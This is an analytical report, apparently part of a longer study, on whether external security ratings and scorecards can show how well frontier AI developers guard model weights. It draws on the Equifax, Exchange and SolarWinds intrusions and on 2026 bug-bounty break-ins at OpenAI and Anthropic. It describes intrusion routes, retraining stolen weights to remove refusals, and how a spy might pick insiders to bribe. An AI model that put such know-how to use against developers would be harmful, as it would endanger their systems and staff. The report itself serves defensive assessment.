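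More surprisingly, municipalities often disagreed with a national emergency response team about which servers were theirs. The team warns municipalities about flaws, using lists of internet addresses that the municipalities themselves have registered. In the researchers' sample, the team attributed 27 flawed servers to municipalities, but their IT departments regarded only nine as theirs. The departments also accepted responsibility for six servers that the team had not attributed to them. Some of the disputed servers were probably "shadow IT", meaning systems that other departments had set up without involving the IT staff.

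Two-thirds of the flaws that the response team could see were therefore on servers that the IT department didn't consider its own. These flaws are weak evidence of how well the department maintains the systems it knows about, but they show that the organization has lost track of some of its equipment. That is a security failure, because an attacker can break in through a forgotten server.

Visible faults thus seem to be better evidence of how well an organization keeps track of its machines than of how diligent it is in general. An AI developer might keep its model weights on a few closely guarded machines and still forget a web server set up for a conference. The server would lower its grade, and it would get no credit for guarding the weights. It would therefore score worse than a developer that kept its public servers tidy but handled its weights carelessly.

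### Raising the score without raising security

Companies can also deliberately change the signs that raters see. When a customer or insurer demands a better grade, the cheapest way to get one is to fix whatever the rater counts. Three of the four raters in Keskin and colleagues' study showed the researchers how the university's score would improve if it followed the raters' recommendations.

Many of these repairs are useful. Closing an exposed database port, for example, removes a real weakness, whatever the company's motive. Other repairs raise the score without making the company more secure.

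Birch, the invented company with 5,000 addresses, has a score of 83. If it renews its 60 expired certificates and configures its 80 outdated servers to hide their software versions, the scanner finds no faults of either kind, and Birch's weighted sum falls from 0.85 to 0.40. Its score rises to 92 and its grade from B to A, although it still has the five exposed databases, ten infected machines and 80 outdated servers.

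Real scores can be similarly sensitive to a single repair. Hanad and colleagues estimated what organizations would gain by publishing a DMARC record for their mail. Their model predicted an average gain of 9.7 points on the platform's mail score for the 51 organizations that could make the change. In four cases that the researchers describe in detail, the gain was 25 to 30 points, according to reference values based on real configurations. The repair is worthwhile, but a company can make it by editing a public record, without changing its internal systems. The effect on an overall grade would be much smaller, since all mail records together make up only 3 percent of Bitsight's rating.

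None of the breach studies measures how many companies manage their scores in this way. If the practice became common, companies with valid certificates would eventually be breached about as often as those without, and a rater that sets its weights from breach data would lower the weight of certificates at its next update. This correction depends on data from thousands of companies, so it wouldn't work for frontier developers. A handful of them could improve their public servers to raise their scores without visibly changing the statistics.

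### Ratings lose influence

Corporate buyers are also losing interest in the grades. In 2021, an analyst at Forrester, a research firm that evaluates rating companies for its clients, wrote that the market wasn't ready for large companies. Forrester (2024) named trust as the most important thing the products had lacked, and blamed badly explained scoring and exaggerated findings, among other faults. Forrester's *Announcing The Cybersecurity Risk Ratings Platforms Landscape, Q4 2025* (2025) predicted that ratings would become a commodity, which customers would increasingly get as part of broader products for managing suppliers and internet-facing systems.

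Forrester's *Cyber Risk Ratings Fade Out; Actionable Intelligence Takes The Spotlight* (April 2026) goes further, predicting that ratings will gradually lose influence and that information that helps customers reduce risk will become the main source of value. For example, a customer would learn that a supplier's login server has a flaw that criminals began exploiting this week, instead of learning that the supplier's rating has dropped from 700 to 640. The customer could then ask for an immediate repair. Forrester's analyst adds that scans of external systems "can only tell you so much", and that raters need detailed knowledge of attackers to help customers decide which problems to fix first.

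The judgment draws on conversations with raters and customers, so it is good evidence of what buyers want, but it doesn't test whether the scores are accurate. In November 2026 the analyst Paul McKay reported on Forrester's *Cybersecurity Trends* page that security chiefs were tired of ratings and couldn't trust the data behind them. If so, better presentation alone won't solve the problem, because the more actionable products use much of the same data.

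The raters have largely accepted the change. When Bitsight (2026) announced its high marks in Forrester's 2026 evaluation, it described a shift from "static ratings" to intelligence and quoted Forrester's view that the real value lies in the data underneath a rating. That view suits Bitsight, which sells the data, but quoting it is also a notable concession from the firm that founded the rating business.

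For judging AI developers, individual findings have some advantages over a grade. A developer can check a report of an exposed database and fix the problem, and the finding doesn't depend on secret weights or on breach records from other industries. But a list of findings doesn't rank the developers. Someone would still have to decide whether an exposed database at one is worse than ten outdated servers at another, which again requires setting weights.

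Forrester wants raters to add knowledge of attackers, but that knowledge also has reliability problems. Ethembabaoglu compared seven commercial suppliers of threat intelligence, using 14 years of data with 13.5 million technical traces of attacks (such as addresses and files the attackers had used). Only about 1 percent of the traces appeared in more than one supplier's data. Most of the hacking groups that one supplier tracked were missing from another's list. When several suppliers had the same trace, they often disagreed about which group had left it, but they mostly agreed on the country.

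## Case reports: what state intrusions looked like from outside

The breach studies include too little espionage to show whether a rating would have predicted it. Official investigations of individual intrusions can show how state attackers got in and whether an outsider could have seen the weakness beforehand. The US government has published details of three such intrusions. It blames people tied to the Chinese state for the 2017 theft of consumer records from the credit bureau Equifax and the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange mail servers. It blames Russian intelligence for the compromise of the software company SolarWinds, which became public in December 2020.

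### Equifax: a known flaw on a public website

Equifax is one of the three big American companies that keep records of people's debts and payments. *Data Protection*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor), describes the intrusion into Equifax's systems, based largely on what Equifax told the office. On March 8, 2017, a federal cybersecurity team publicly identified a flaw in Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building web applications. The flaw let attackers run commands on a machine running an affected version. Two days later, unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems for the flaw and found it on the website where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. They confirmed they could run commands but took nothing.

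The theft began on May 13. Attackers sent queries from the dispute website to other databases and found a data store containing unencrypted usernames and passwords. They used these logins to expand their access from the three databases connected to the website to 48 unrelated ones. They ran about 9,000 queries and removed the results in small portions that looked like ordinary encrypted web traffic. Equifax noticed the attack on July 29.

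In February 2020 a grand jury indicted four members of the Chinese military on charges of hacking Equifax. According to *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud*, by the U.S. Department of Justice, they stole data on about 145 million Americans and Equifax's database designs. They allegedly routed their traffic through about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries and wiped log files every day. Prosecutors have not proved these charges in court.

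If the charges are true, a military unit that took great care to hide its tracks got in through a flaw that had been public for two months. Anyone who looked for the flaw could have found it, and the first intruders may have come across Equifax by chance. Claims Journal (2017) cites an expert who thought they probably "spammed" the whole internet in search of vulnerable machines, as ordinary criminals do. GAO treats the entries in March and May as separate incidents, so the thieves may not have been the people who first found the flaw.

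The first entry came only two days after the flaw became public, so a rater that scans every ten days, as SecurityScorecard mostly does, could hardly have warned of it in time. There were about nine weeks before the theft itself, but the flaw was hard to find. Equifax's own security team scanned for it on March 9 and found nothing because, according to IT World Canada's *Congress report*, the team scanned the server's top-level folder and Struts was in a folder below. A rater that reads only the software version a server reports could easily have missed it too. The outsiders who found the flaw on March 10 tested for it directly, as Black Kite did years later for Rapid Reset.

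TechBeacon quotes from a Bitsight report dated September 8, 2017, the day after Equifax announced the breach. Bitsight gave Equifax an F for application security over the previous 60 days, which put it in the bottom 10 percent of companies, and a D for patching, which put it in the bottom 30 percent. Bitsight also reported that Equifax's patching had worsened steadily over the past year. Around the same time, MSCI, which compiles stock indexes and rates companies' social and governance records, gave Equifax zero out of ten for privacy and data security.

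| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | MSCI gives Equifax a zero |
| September 2016 | Start of the year in which Bitsight sees patching get worse |
| March 8, 2017 | The Struts flaw becomes public |
| March 9 | Equifax's own scan misses the flaw |
| March 10 | Outsiders find the flaw by scanning |
| May 13 | Attackers begin to take data |
| About July 10 | Start of the 60 days covered by Bitsight's F |
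| July 29 | Equifax discovers the intrusion |
| September 7 | Equifax announces the breach |

The F could not have served as a warning, because it covers a period that started eight weeks after the theft began. The patching grade is better evidence for ratings, because part of its decline probably came before March 2017 and slow patching let the attackers in.

But three in ten companies had a D or worse for patching. Even if every company that later suffered a breach had been among them, a grade that low would have multiplied a company's estimated risk by at most 3.3 (1 divided by 0.3). If 2 percent of companies have a breach in a year, the risk for a company with a poor patching grade would be less than 7 percent. The grade would have given a bank that relied on Equifax a reason to ask about Equifax's updates, but little reason to expect one of the largest data thefts in American history.

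MSCI's warning came seven months before the first entry. Newman reports in *Equifax Flunked Index Provider's Cybersecurity Test A Year Ago* that MSCI found no evidence that Equifax had plans for a data breach or regularly audited its security. MSCI also cited an earlier theft of tax and salary data on 431,000 employees of Kroger, an Equifax client. It was judging Equifax's policies and history, apparently without scanning anything. Its judgments turned out to be right, but Newman doesn't mention how many other companies got a zero and had no breach, so the case can't show that such reviews predict breaches better than scans do.

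An independent researcher also got closer to the problem than either assessment did. Vice reports that the researcher warned Equifax in 2016 about a different public website that exposed similar data. The site was still online when the thieves broke in. By examining one company closely, the researcher found a specific, serious weakness that a grade would have reduced to a few points.

### Behind the website

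The House Oversight Committee (2018), in *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach*, called the breach "entirely preventable". Installing one update would have fixed the website flaw that let the attackers in, but several failures inside the company allowed them to take nearly 150 million people's records. Equifax had left passwords unencrypted, and the House investigators also blamed it for not dividing its network into separate parts. An outside scan can't detect either failure. Mike Lloyd of the security company RedSeal, quoted in Krebs on Security (2018), compared an outside score to judging a building's fire risk from "a photograph from across the street".

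The attackers stayed hidden for 76 days partly because of an expired certificate. Equifax had a device for inspecting network traffic, but the certificate it needed to read encrypted traffic had expired about ten months before the breach, so the device let that traffic through unchecked. When an administrator renewed the certificate, signs of the intrusion appeared at once.

This certificate was on internal equipment, where a scan would presumably not have found it, but raters hope to infer this kind of neglect from public certificates. In April 2018 Krebs on Security reported an expired certificate on the Equifax site where consumers freeze their credit files. Equifax took two weeks to replace it, and a week later Krebs found another on a related site. Krebs takes repeated, lasting faults like these as a sign of neglect inside the company too.

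Equifax fits that pattern well. But the journalist found the public certificates a year after the breach, when the company was under heavy scrutiny, and we can't infer much about companies in general from one match. The weak correlations that Edwards and colleagues found between such faults and infections are better evidence.

### Exchange: a visible server with an unknown flaw

The Exchange attackers also came in through machines that anyone could reach from the internet, but they used flaws that almost nobody knew about. In March 2021 Microsoft disclosed that attackers were exploiting zero-day flaws in Exchange Server, its email and calendar software. A zero-day flaw has no fix yet, because the public and usually the maker have only just learned of it. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) reports that the attacks had begun as early as January. The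 flaws affected organizations that ran Exchange on their own premises, and Microsoft estimated that about 400,000 customers were at risk. The White House attributed the operations with high confidence to hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security.

The first flaw let attackers send a request that the server treated as its own. They could then use other flaws to gain more privileges and install a web shell, a script for controlling the server remotely. From there they could read email, steal logins and try to reach other systems on the network.

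In January and February 2021, a rater could have seen which organizations had an Exchange server facing the internet, but not the flaws, because no public list of known flaws included them. A server with every available update was as vulnerable to the attack as an unpatched one of the same version, so a good patching grade offered no reassurance. At most, a rater could have marked organizations down for running their own mail server, which has to accept outside connections if staff use it from home.

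After Microsoft released its updates, scans helped find the servers that still needed them. But the updates didn't remove web shells that attackers had already installed. So an organization could update its server within days, earn a good grade for speed and still have intruders reading its email.

For this reason the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told agencies to search their networks for traces of intruders as well as install the updates. Agencies also had to report whether their servers kept logs and whether security staff monitored them. GAO found that agencies had preserved different amounts of data, which limited the evidence they could collect. How well an organization could tell whether it was a victim therefore depended on records that outsiders couldn't see.

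### SolarWinds: a trusted update

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks, including those of many federal agencies. Attackers whom the US government identified as the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service used the company to reach its customers. According to an earlier GAO post, they first added test code to Orion as a "dry run", then began inserting hidden malicious code in February 2020. SolarWinds unknowingly sent this code to customers in its own updates.

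Customers could download the affected updates from late March to early June 2020. On a customer's network, the malicious file did nothing for about two weeks. It then sent information about the system to the attackers, who decided whether to go further. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received the code, but that the attackers actually compromised fewer than 100. A national security official said nine federal agencies were among them.

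The state of a customer's public servers made no difference to whether it received the malicious code. Raters reward companies for installing updates quickly, but customers that did so got the code sooner, and those that skipped the spring updates avoided it. The attackers then picked fewer than one in 180 of the possible recipients. GAO describes those picked as customers of high intelligence value, so what a customer had mattered more than how well it appeared to defend itself. The attackers would probably have picked a frontier AI developer too.

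CISA described the Orion update as one of the initial routes the attackers used in the campaign, so even a customer that knew not to install Orion could not have been sure of avoiding the attackers.

A scan of SolarWinds itself might have done more, depending on how the attackers first got in. According to its chief executive, they were in its networks as early as January 2019. When customers asked Bitsight's experts how the attack had started, after it became public, the experts didn't know, according to Graham in *The Bitsight Team Answers Your Questions About The SolarWinds Hack*. They could say only that the attackers had inserted code on the build server, the machine that turns programmers' work into the finished product. Outsiders can't see a build server or how a company checks its output, so a scan could at best have found the weakness that let the attackers reach it.

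Black Kite later found three warning signals in its own data, going back to 2018: exploits that hackers had shared, poor management of login credentials, and related web domains that hackers had bought. It picked them out after learning that SolarWinds was a victim. The signals would count as evidence only if companies that escaped attack showed them less often. The domains were mostly registered in China, which is unexpected for a Russian operation, although attackers sometimes disguise where they come from. Black Kite itself warns that "letter scores are not signals" and doubts that anyone could have prevented the attack.

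A former security adviser with inside knowledge of SolarWinds did warn the company before the attack. *SolarWinds Adviser Warned of Lax Security Years Before Hack* (Dissent, 2020) quotes a Bloomberg report in which he said he had given management a 23-page presentation on the company's security risks, with a plan for reducing them, and that management ignored it. This is his own account of a dispute with a former client, but Bloomberg's reporter had seen the presentation.

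Monitoring inside the network also made a difference among customers. Most detection tools missed the malicious code, and the campaign went undiscovered for nine months, according to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations. But the security company Palo Alto Networks detected and stopped the intrusion on its own network before the campaign became public. The article criticizes the company for not sharing what it had found, and suggests that other companies may have stopped the attackers too. A scan of these companies' public servers would not have shown which of them could detect and stop the intrusion.

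### Grades after the news

Some figures raters quote about these attacks measure a reaction to the news. In a document published by the US House of Representatives, SecurityScorecard (2022) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's score fell 15 points, from a B to a C, after the SolarWinds announcement. SecurityScorecard presents this drop as an advantage over the government's own security score for the department, which had stayed fairly stable over the year. It calculates that the department was twice as likely to suffer an attack the day after the announcement as the day before.

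The department's actual risk almost certainly didn't double overnight. Any intruders who had come in through Orion had been there for months. If there were none, the announcement didn't weaken the department's defenses, and CISA's order to disconnect affected copies of Orion should have strengthened them. The announcement changed how much outsiders knew. A score that falls on such news may become more accurate, but by then customers can read the same news in a newspaper.

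The public record is also probably biased in the raters' favor. Outsiders usually learn a victim's earlier grade only if a rater or a customer releases it, and a rater has good reason to publicize a poor grade that came before a breach but no reason to publicize a good one. Bitsight published a report on Equifax a day after the breach became public. It gave no earlier rating for SolarWinds when it answered customers' questions about that company, though this doesn't prove the rating was good. A fair test would start from a list of confirmed state intrusions and look up every victim's grade from before the attackers got in.

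### What attackers do when the easy way is closed

An intelligence service has little reason to use a zero-day flaw, or spend months inside a supplier, when it can enter a target through an old flaw on a public website, as the attackers did at Equifax. The Exchange and SolarWinds attackers used other methods, which worked against organizations whose visible systems were in good order.

A bad grade is therefore worth taking seriously even if the worry is a foreign state, because states use the same openings as criminals. A good grade is much weaker evidence, because it suggests only that attackers would have to use a method that takes more resources. It doesn't show whether the organization could withstand that method, and a state that badly wants an AI developer's model weights has the resources to use it.

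Three cases can't show how often states use each method. These three are well known because they affected huge numbers of people or organizations and because investigators could reconstruct what happened. A quiet theft from a single company would be less likely to lead to a public inquiry, and there is no reason to assume it would begin the same way.

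## Outside assessments of AI developers so far

Several organizations publish grades of AI developers, but many of these grades measure how a model behaves instead of how well the company protects its systems and model weights. Outsiders have studied the companies' security by scanning the internet, reading what the companies publish and trying to break in.

### The company and its product

AI developers' products have safeguards meant to stop users from obtaining, for example, instructions for making a weapon. Anyone with an account can test these safeguards by entering hostile requests. Leaderboards such as the one from the research organization FAR.AI rank models by how easily such requests succeed.

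The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, launched a similar service called RiskRubric in September 2025. Its software runs automated attacks on each model, collects public information about it, and gives it a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F. Security is one of the six qualities it rates, so the result looks much like a grade from Bitsight or SecurityScorecard, but it describes a model rather than a company's network.

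A model can refuse every harmful request even if its developer keeps the weights on a poorly secured server. A thief who copied the weights could retrain the model to stop refusing, so a good grade for safeguards means little if the weights are stolen. A developer could also secure its weights very well and still sell access to a model that helps criminals.

### Grades from internet scans

The most widely reported scan-based grades come from Cybernews, a news site that reviews security products and earns commissions when readers buy them. Its Business Digital Index grades companies from A to F. According to Tech.co's *Study*, the grades draw on Cybernews's own scans, search engines for internet-connected devices, and the reputation of a company's IP addresses and domains. The commercial raters use much the same sources.

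| Cybernews project | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Business Digital Index, 2024 | Companies worldwide | 63% scored D or worse |
| Business Digital Index, 2025 | 10 providers of language models | Half got an A, OpenAI a D, Inflection AI an F |
| Business Digital Index, 2025 | 52 AI web tools | 84% had had at least one data breach |
| AI Trustworthiness Ranking, 2026 | 500 AI companies in 36 countries | Security scores averaged 32 out of 100 |

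Press coverage presented the ten providers' results as alarming, although they were much better than most companies' results if Cybernews graded both groups the same way. MadTech Mag's *Cybernews Business Digital Index reveals major shortcomings in corporate customer data security* (2024) had reported that 63 percent of all the companies in the index scored D or worse.

The detailed findings are hard to use for comparing developers. All ten providers had faults in their encryption settings, including the five rated A. Business News Wales reports that most also had weaknesses in their hosting, and that only AI21 Labs and Anthropic avoided major ones. Security Today's *Analysis of AI Tools Shows 85 Percent Have Been Breached* (2025) reports that every AI productivity tool in the sample had faults in both areas.

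Cybernews also found that 35 percent of employees at the AI search company Perplexity, and 33 percent at the research group EleutherAI, were using passwords that had already leaked. But an outsider can't see which passwords work inside a company. The researchers probably found the same password more than once beside an employee's email address in collections of stolen logins, which would show that the person once reused a password somewhere, perhaps on a shopping site. Bitsight and SecurityScorecard leave leaked logins out of their scores.

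Tech.co reported in a headline that OpenAI had been "breached more than 1000 times". Nobody has reported a thousand separate break-ins at OpenAI, so the figure probably counts leaked records or logins. A famous company with many employees will have more of these than a small competitor, regardless of its defenses.

The 2026 ranking covers far more companies but mixes security with other matters. Compare the Cloud's *Security Scores Average 32/100 as Cybernews Ranks 500 AI Companies on Trustworthiness* lists four weighted parts: security, data privacy, organizational transparency and public perception. Transparency averaged 90, largely because basic corporate information is public. Any company that scores above 75 overall is named an "AI Trustworthiness Leader". If the four parts counted equally, a company with the average security score of 32 could earn that title by averaging 90 on the other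 three. A buyer worried about break-ins should therefore look only at the security score.

The major raters don't seem to have published a comparison of frontier developers. SecurityScorecard's public profile of OpenAI is mostly a general explanation of the rating method. This fits the rating industry's norm against publishing individual companies' ratings, and it has left the public debate to a news site whose method is less well documented than the raters'.

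### Open databases and leaked keys

The security company Wiz looks for specific weaknesses instead of assigning grades. In January 2025, just after the Chinese developer DeepSeek became famous, Wiz's researchers examined its public domains and found about 30 subdomains, most of them ordinary. Two unusual open ports led to a database that required no password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. Wiz alerted DeepSeek, which closed the database in less than an hour, according to Wiz's technology chief.

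An open database port is one of the signals that raters collect, and here it exposed confidential data directly, which makes this a strong example of what can be found from outside. But the database contained chats and logs, and DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models for anyone to download, so this one finding is weak evidence of how well a company would protect weights that it wanted to keep secret.

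Wiz published a broader search in November 2025. Its researchers looked for working keys and passwords that staff at the 50 leading private AI companies on Forbes's list had accidentally published on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They searched current files, old versions, deleted copies and the personal accounts of people who worked on the companies' code. They found verified leaks at 65 percent of the companies. Almost half of Wiz's warnings never reached the company or got no answer.

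Wiz reported a leaked key that matters more here than any of the grades, because it gave access to about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share models. An outsider could have used the key, which belonged to a company Wiz didn't name, to reach model weights without inside help. Outside observation can therefore sometimes reveal that weights are exposed. Most of the leaks were less serious, though, and the company may not keep its best models in that account.

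A search like this can reveal a weakness but can't show that a company is secure, because researchers who find no leaked keys may be missing code that the company has moved to a place they can't search. Wiz also named only a few of the companies, so its results don't provide a ranking.

Wiz has a commercial interest, since it sells tools for finding such leaks. In March 2025 Google, itself a frontier developer, agreed to buy Wiz, which searched Google's competitors while the acquisition was pending. The results aren't necessarily biased, because anyone can check a leaked key while it still works. But if Wiz regularly ranked AI developers, it would have a conflict of interest.

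### Scorecards built from documents

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains. The index uses what the companies publish, news reports, results on public tests, and answers to a 35-question survey that five of the nine returned. It includes evidence up to June 3, 2026.

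On its website, the Future of Life Institute describes the index as rating companies on "key safety and security domains". But the institute writes in its section on limitations that it can't assess critical practices such as investment in protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose them. Instead it looks at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks their models pose. Those assessments mostly test whether a model can help someone hack others, not whether someone can hack the developer.

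Several indicators sound like information security, but few deal with the company's own defenses:

| Indicator | What the reviewers look at | Does it cover the company's own defenses? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Whether the developer tests its models for abilities such as hacking | No |
| Bug bounties for system vulnerabilities | Rewards for finding safety problems in a model's behavior | No |
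| Protecting safeguards from fine-tuning | Whether customers can remove a model's safeguards by retraining it | No |
| User privacy | Whether user data is safe from extraction, exposure and misuse by models | Partly |
| Risk treatment | The published plan for containing and controlling models | Partly |

The risk treatment indicator comes closest. The institute took it from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' safety frameworks (documents describing how they will handle dangerous models). The indicator covers containment, safeguards on released models and evidence that a model is safe. In SaferAI's scheme, containment consists largely of security measures that control access to a model.

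Seven experts read the evidence and assign letter grades, each in the domains they know. They grade whole domains, not single indicators, and may weight the indicators as they like. The institute averages the experts' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains. Suppose an expert gives the four indicators in the safety framework domain equal weight and treats containment as a third of risk treatment. If the others did the same, its share of the overall score would be

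1/6 × 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/72, or about 1.4 percent

An A is worth 4 points on the index's scale and an F zero, so a developer that went from an F to an A on containment would gain about 0.06 points overall. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points and OpenAI second with 2.28. That gap is more than six times as large, so the ranking would hardly change if one of them guarded its weights perfectly and the other didn't guard them at all.

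Even this small share is based on written plans. Reviewers credited Google DeepMind's framework for its sound use of RAND's security levels, which it assigns to abilities future models may have. This lets outsiders hold the company to a stated target. But nobody checked whether DeepMind's systems meet that target, and the institute says it has to assume that official reports are truthful.

The consequences of disclosing nothing vary. DeepSeek and Mistral have no published safety framework and got an F in that domain. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have none either, but they got a D-, partly because reviewers credited their dedicated safety teams. On whistleblower protection, some reviewers found too little information to judge the least open companies, while others noted that there were no reported cases of retaliation. The institute dropped the question about the security of weights, on which almost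 every company discloses nothing.

Dropping it was probably better than giving an F to every company that published nothing about it. If a scorecard lowered grades for not publishing this kind of information, companies could raise their grades by publishing details that would help a thief.

### Estimates of security levels

Independent reviewers have also tried to place developers on RAND's scale from SL1 to SL5, starting from the companies' own claims. By the second half of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their strongest models might help extremists make biological weapons, and that their security would keep such people from stealing the weights.

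The claims were hard to compare. Anthropic said it was highly protected against most attackers, including organized criminals and corporate spies. OpenAI said it had sufficiently minimized the risk, without saying which attackers it meant. DeepMind said it had reached SL2, and xAI said it could stop a motivated non-state attacker.

In 2025, an independent reviewer of these claims found DeepMind's believable, although DeepMind hadn't given evidence for it. The reviewer guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2 and considered xAI's claim very implausible. Anthropic's standard didn't cover insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The reviewer objected that this exception probably covers many employees, and that an outside attacker who takes over one of their accounts gains the same access. If so, the exception also weakens Anthropic's claim to protect against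 outsiders.

That criticism is more useful than the numerical estimates, because readers can check it against Anthropic's published standard. The estimates are one person's judgment of the companies' statements, not based on any test or inspection. Asking more reviewers wouldn't help much, since they would all read the same documents. Such estimates also go out of date quickly. The Future of Life Institute lists AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, two scorecards by Zach Stein-Perlman, among related projects, and says both were last updated in September 2025.

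None of the four companies said in 2025 that it could already stop a determined state attacker, and the reviewer didn't think any of them could.

### Break-ins by outside researchers

Many companies run bug-bounty programs, which let outsiders attack their systems within set rules and report what they find. In 2026 two small security firms used such programs to gain access to systems at the two best-known AI developers.

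The first of these assessments came from Hacktron, a small Indian firm that broke into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) quotes the firm as saying that on July 25 it combined two critical flaws to take over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. Jungco (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours*, reports that one flaw was in a forum and the other in OpenAI's single sign-on, which lets a person use one login for many services. With help from Anthropic's model, the researchers reached internal systems in less than three days.

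A scan could have listed the forum as part of OpenAI's footprint, and might have flagged it if the forum's software had a known flaw. It probably could not have shown that the forum offered a way into employees' accounts. A rater would have taken at most a few points off for the forum.

The second firm, Cathedral, said in October 2026 that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Four former employees of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had founded the firm only months earlier. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' software, which Anthropic used for work such as sales and personnel. According to Cathedral's draft report, the data they reached included meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack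 messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems. Its fullest reply appears in 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Washington Post's reporting. Anthropic said the systems contained business contacts and basic records of user accounts, but the researchers didn't reach customers' conversations with its models, its AI systems' code or the model weights. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had repaired it, and it found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

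Cathedral called the result a wake-up call for American business and described a serious gap between new methods of attack and the defenses of the country's most sensitive technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken some of the program's rules and failed to disclose everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

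The figure of 12 hours may leave out earlier attempts that failed. According to Anthropic, Cathedral spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, without success, before it turned to the suppliers' products.

Cathedral and Anthropic each have a commercial interest in their own account. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, has raised $160 million and recently won contracts with three federal agencies. Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data. The most useful opinion comes from Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, who reviewed the draft report at the Post's request. He said that Cathedral had found a significant problem, that every company struggles with outside software connected to its systems, and that Anthropic could have managed it better. An Anthropic employee who resigned publicly a month earlier had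 already criticized the company for relying on ordinary commercial software.

### What a break-in adds

A scan would probably have missed the route that Cathedral took, because business software often runs under the supplier's addresses. Even a rater that knew which products Anthropic used couldn't have seen what each was allowed to read on Anthropic's systems. A break-in tests these connections directly. It also proves that a weakness can be used, which a scanner's flag leaves in doubt.

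It also tests the defenders, including their monitoring, which a scan can't detect. In Cathedral's case, Anthropic noticed some of the activity on its own and responded within a day, but says it didn't notice everything.

The Business Digital Index gave OpenAI a D and found no major hosting weakness at Anthropic, but small teams later got into both companies. Two cases more than a year after the scans can't refute a grade. They suggest, though, that a public network with few visible weaknesses is little protection against attackers who are willing to look for another way in, as the Exchange and SolarWinds attacks also showed.

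The result is much less clear for the weights. Anthropic may keep them well separated from its business systems, so that the agents couldn't have reached them, or the agents may never have tried, or Anthropic may have cut them off too early. Outsiders can't tell which, and nobody independent has confirmed what the agents did. An anonymous Trump administration official worried that if a few young founders could do this, foreign competitors might not be far behind. That fear is reasonable for business systems, but it doesn't follow that the same competitors could copy the weights, which should be behind further defenses that this test didn't measure.

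The intrusion also does not show that the weights are safe. A researcher in a bug-bounty program has to stop after proving the flaw, but a spy can keep going, as the attackers at Equifax did. A spy could learn from internal messages about advanced models which employees work with the weights, and could use salary records to help choose whom to bribe. To find out how far such an attacker would get, a test team would have to continue from inside the business systems, with Anthropic's permission and with the weights as the target.

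Counting such break-ins or disclosed incidents would be a poor way to rank developers. A developer that threatened researchers with lawsuits would appear in fewer headlines than OpenAI and Anthropic, which allow outsiders to test their systems.

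## Which defenses against states can be seen from outside

Neither the scans nor the break-ins showed how well any developer protects its model weights. To judge how much of that protection an outsider could observe, we need a list of the ways to steal weights. The most complete public list is in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report that introduced the scale from SL1 to SL5.

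### Attackers and security levels

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It used their answers to define five classes of attack, OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for operational capacity). The classes describe operations rather than organizations, so the same intelligence service can run both routine operations (OC4) and top-priority ones (OC5). Each of RAND's security levels is the protection needed to stop the attack class with the same number.

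| Level | Attacks it should stop | Typical attackers | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and better hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular updates |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional attacks | Professional hackers working alone, capable groups on low-priority jobs | Weights only on servers, bug bounties |
| SL3 | Organized crime and insiders | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Restricted software for using the weights, an insider threat program |
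| SL4 | Standard state operations | Leading intelligence services | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority state operations | The most capable states, a handful of times | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The higher security levels give weaker assurance. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" the attacks in its class, but SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system would thwart most of the attacks in its class. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and expected that reaching it would take help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but not on those for SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Even an inspector who found every SL5 measure in place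 couldn't be sure that the weights were safe from a determined state.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary, puts frontier developers at roughly SL3 today, somewhat higher than the independent reviewer's guess for OpenAI in 2025. Both are outsiders' estimates. If the commentary is right, the developers' defenses are built to stop criminals and insiders, not states.

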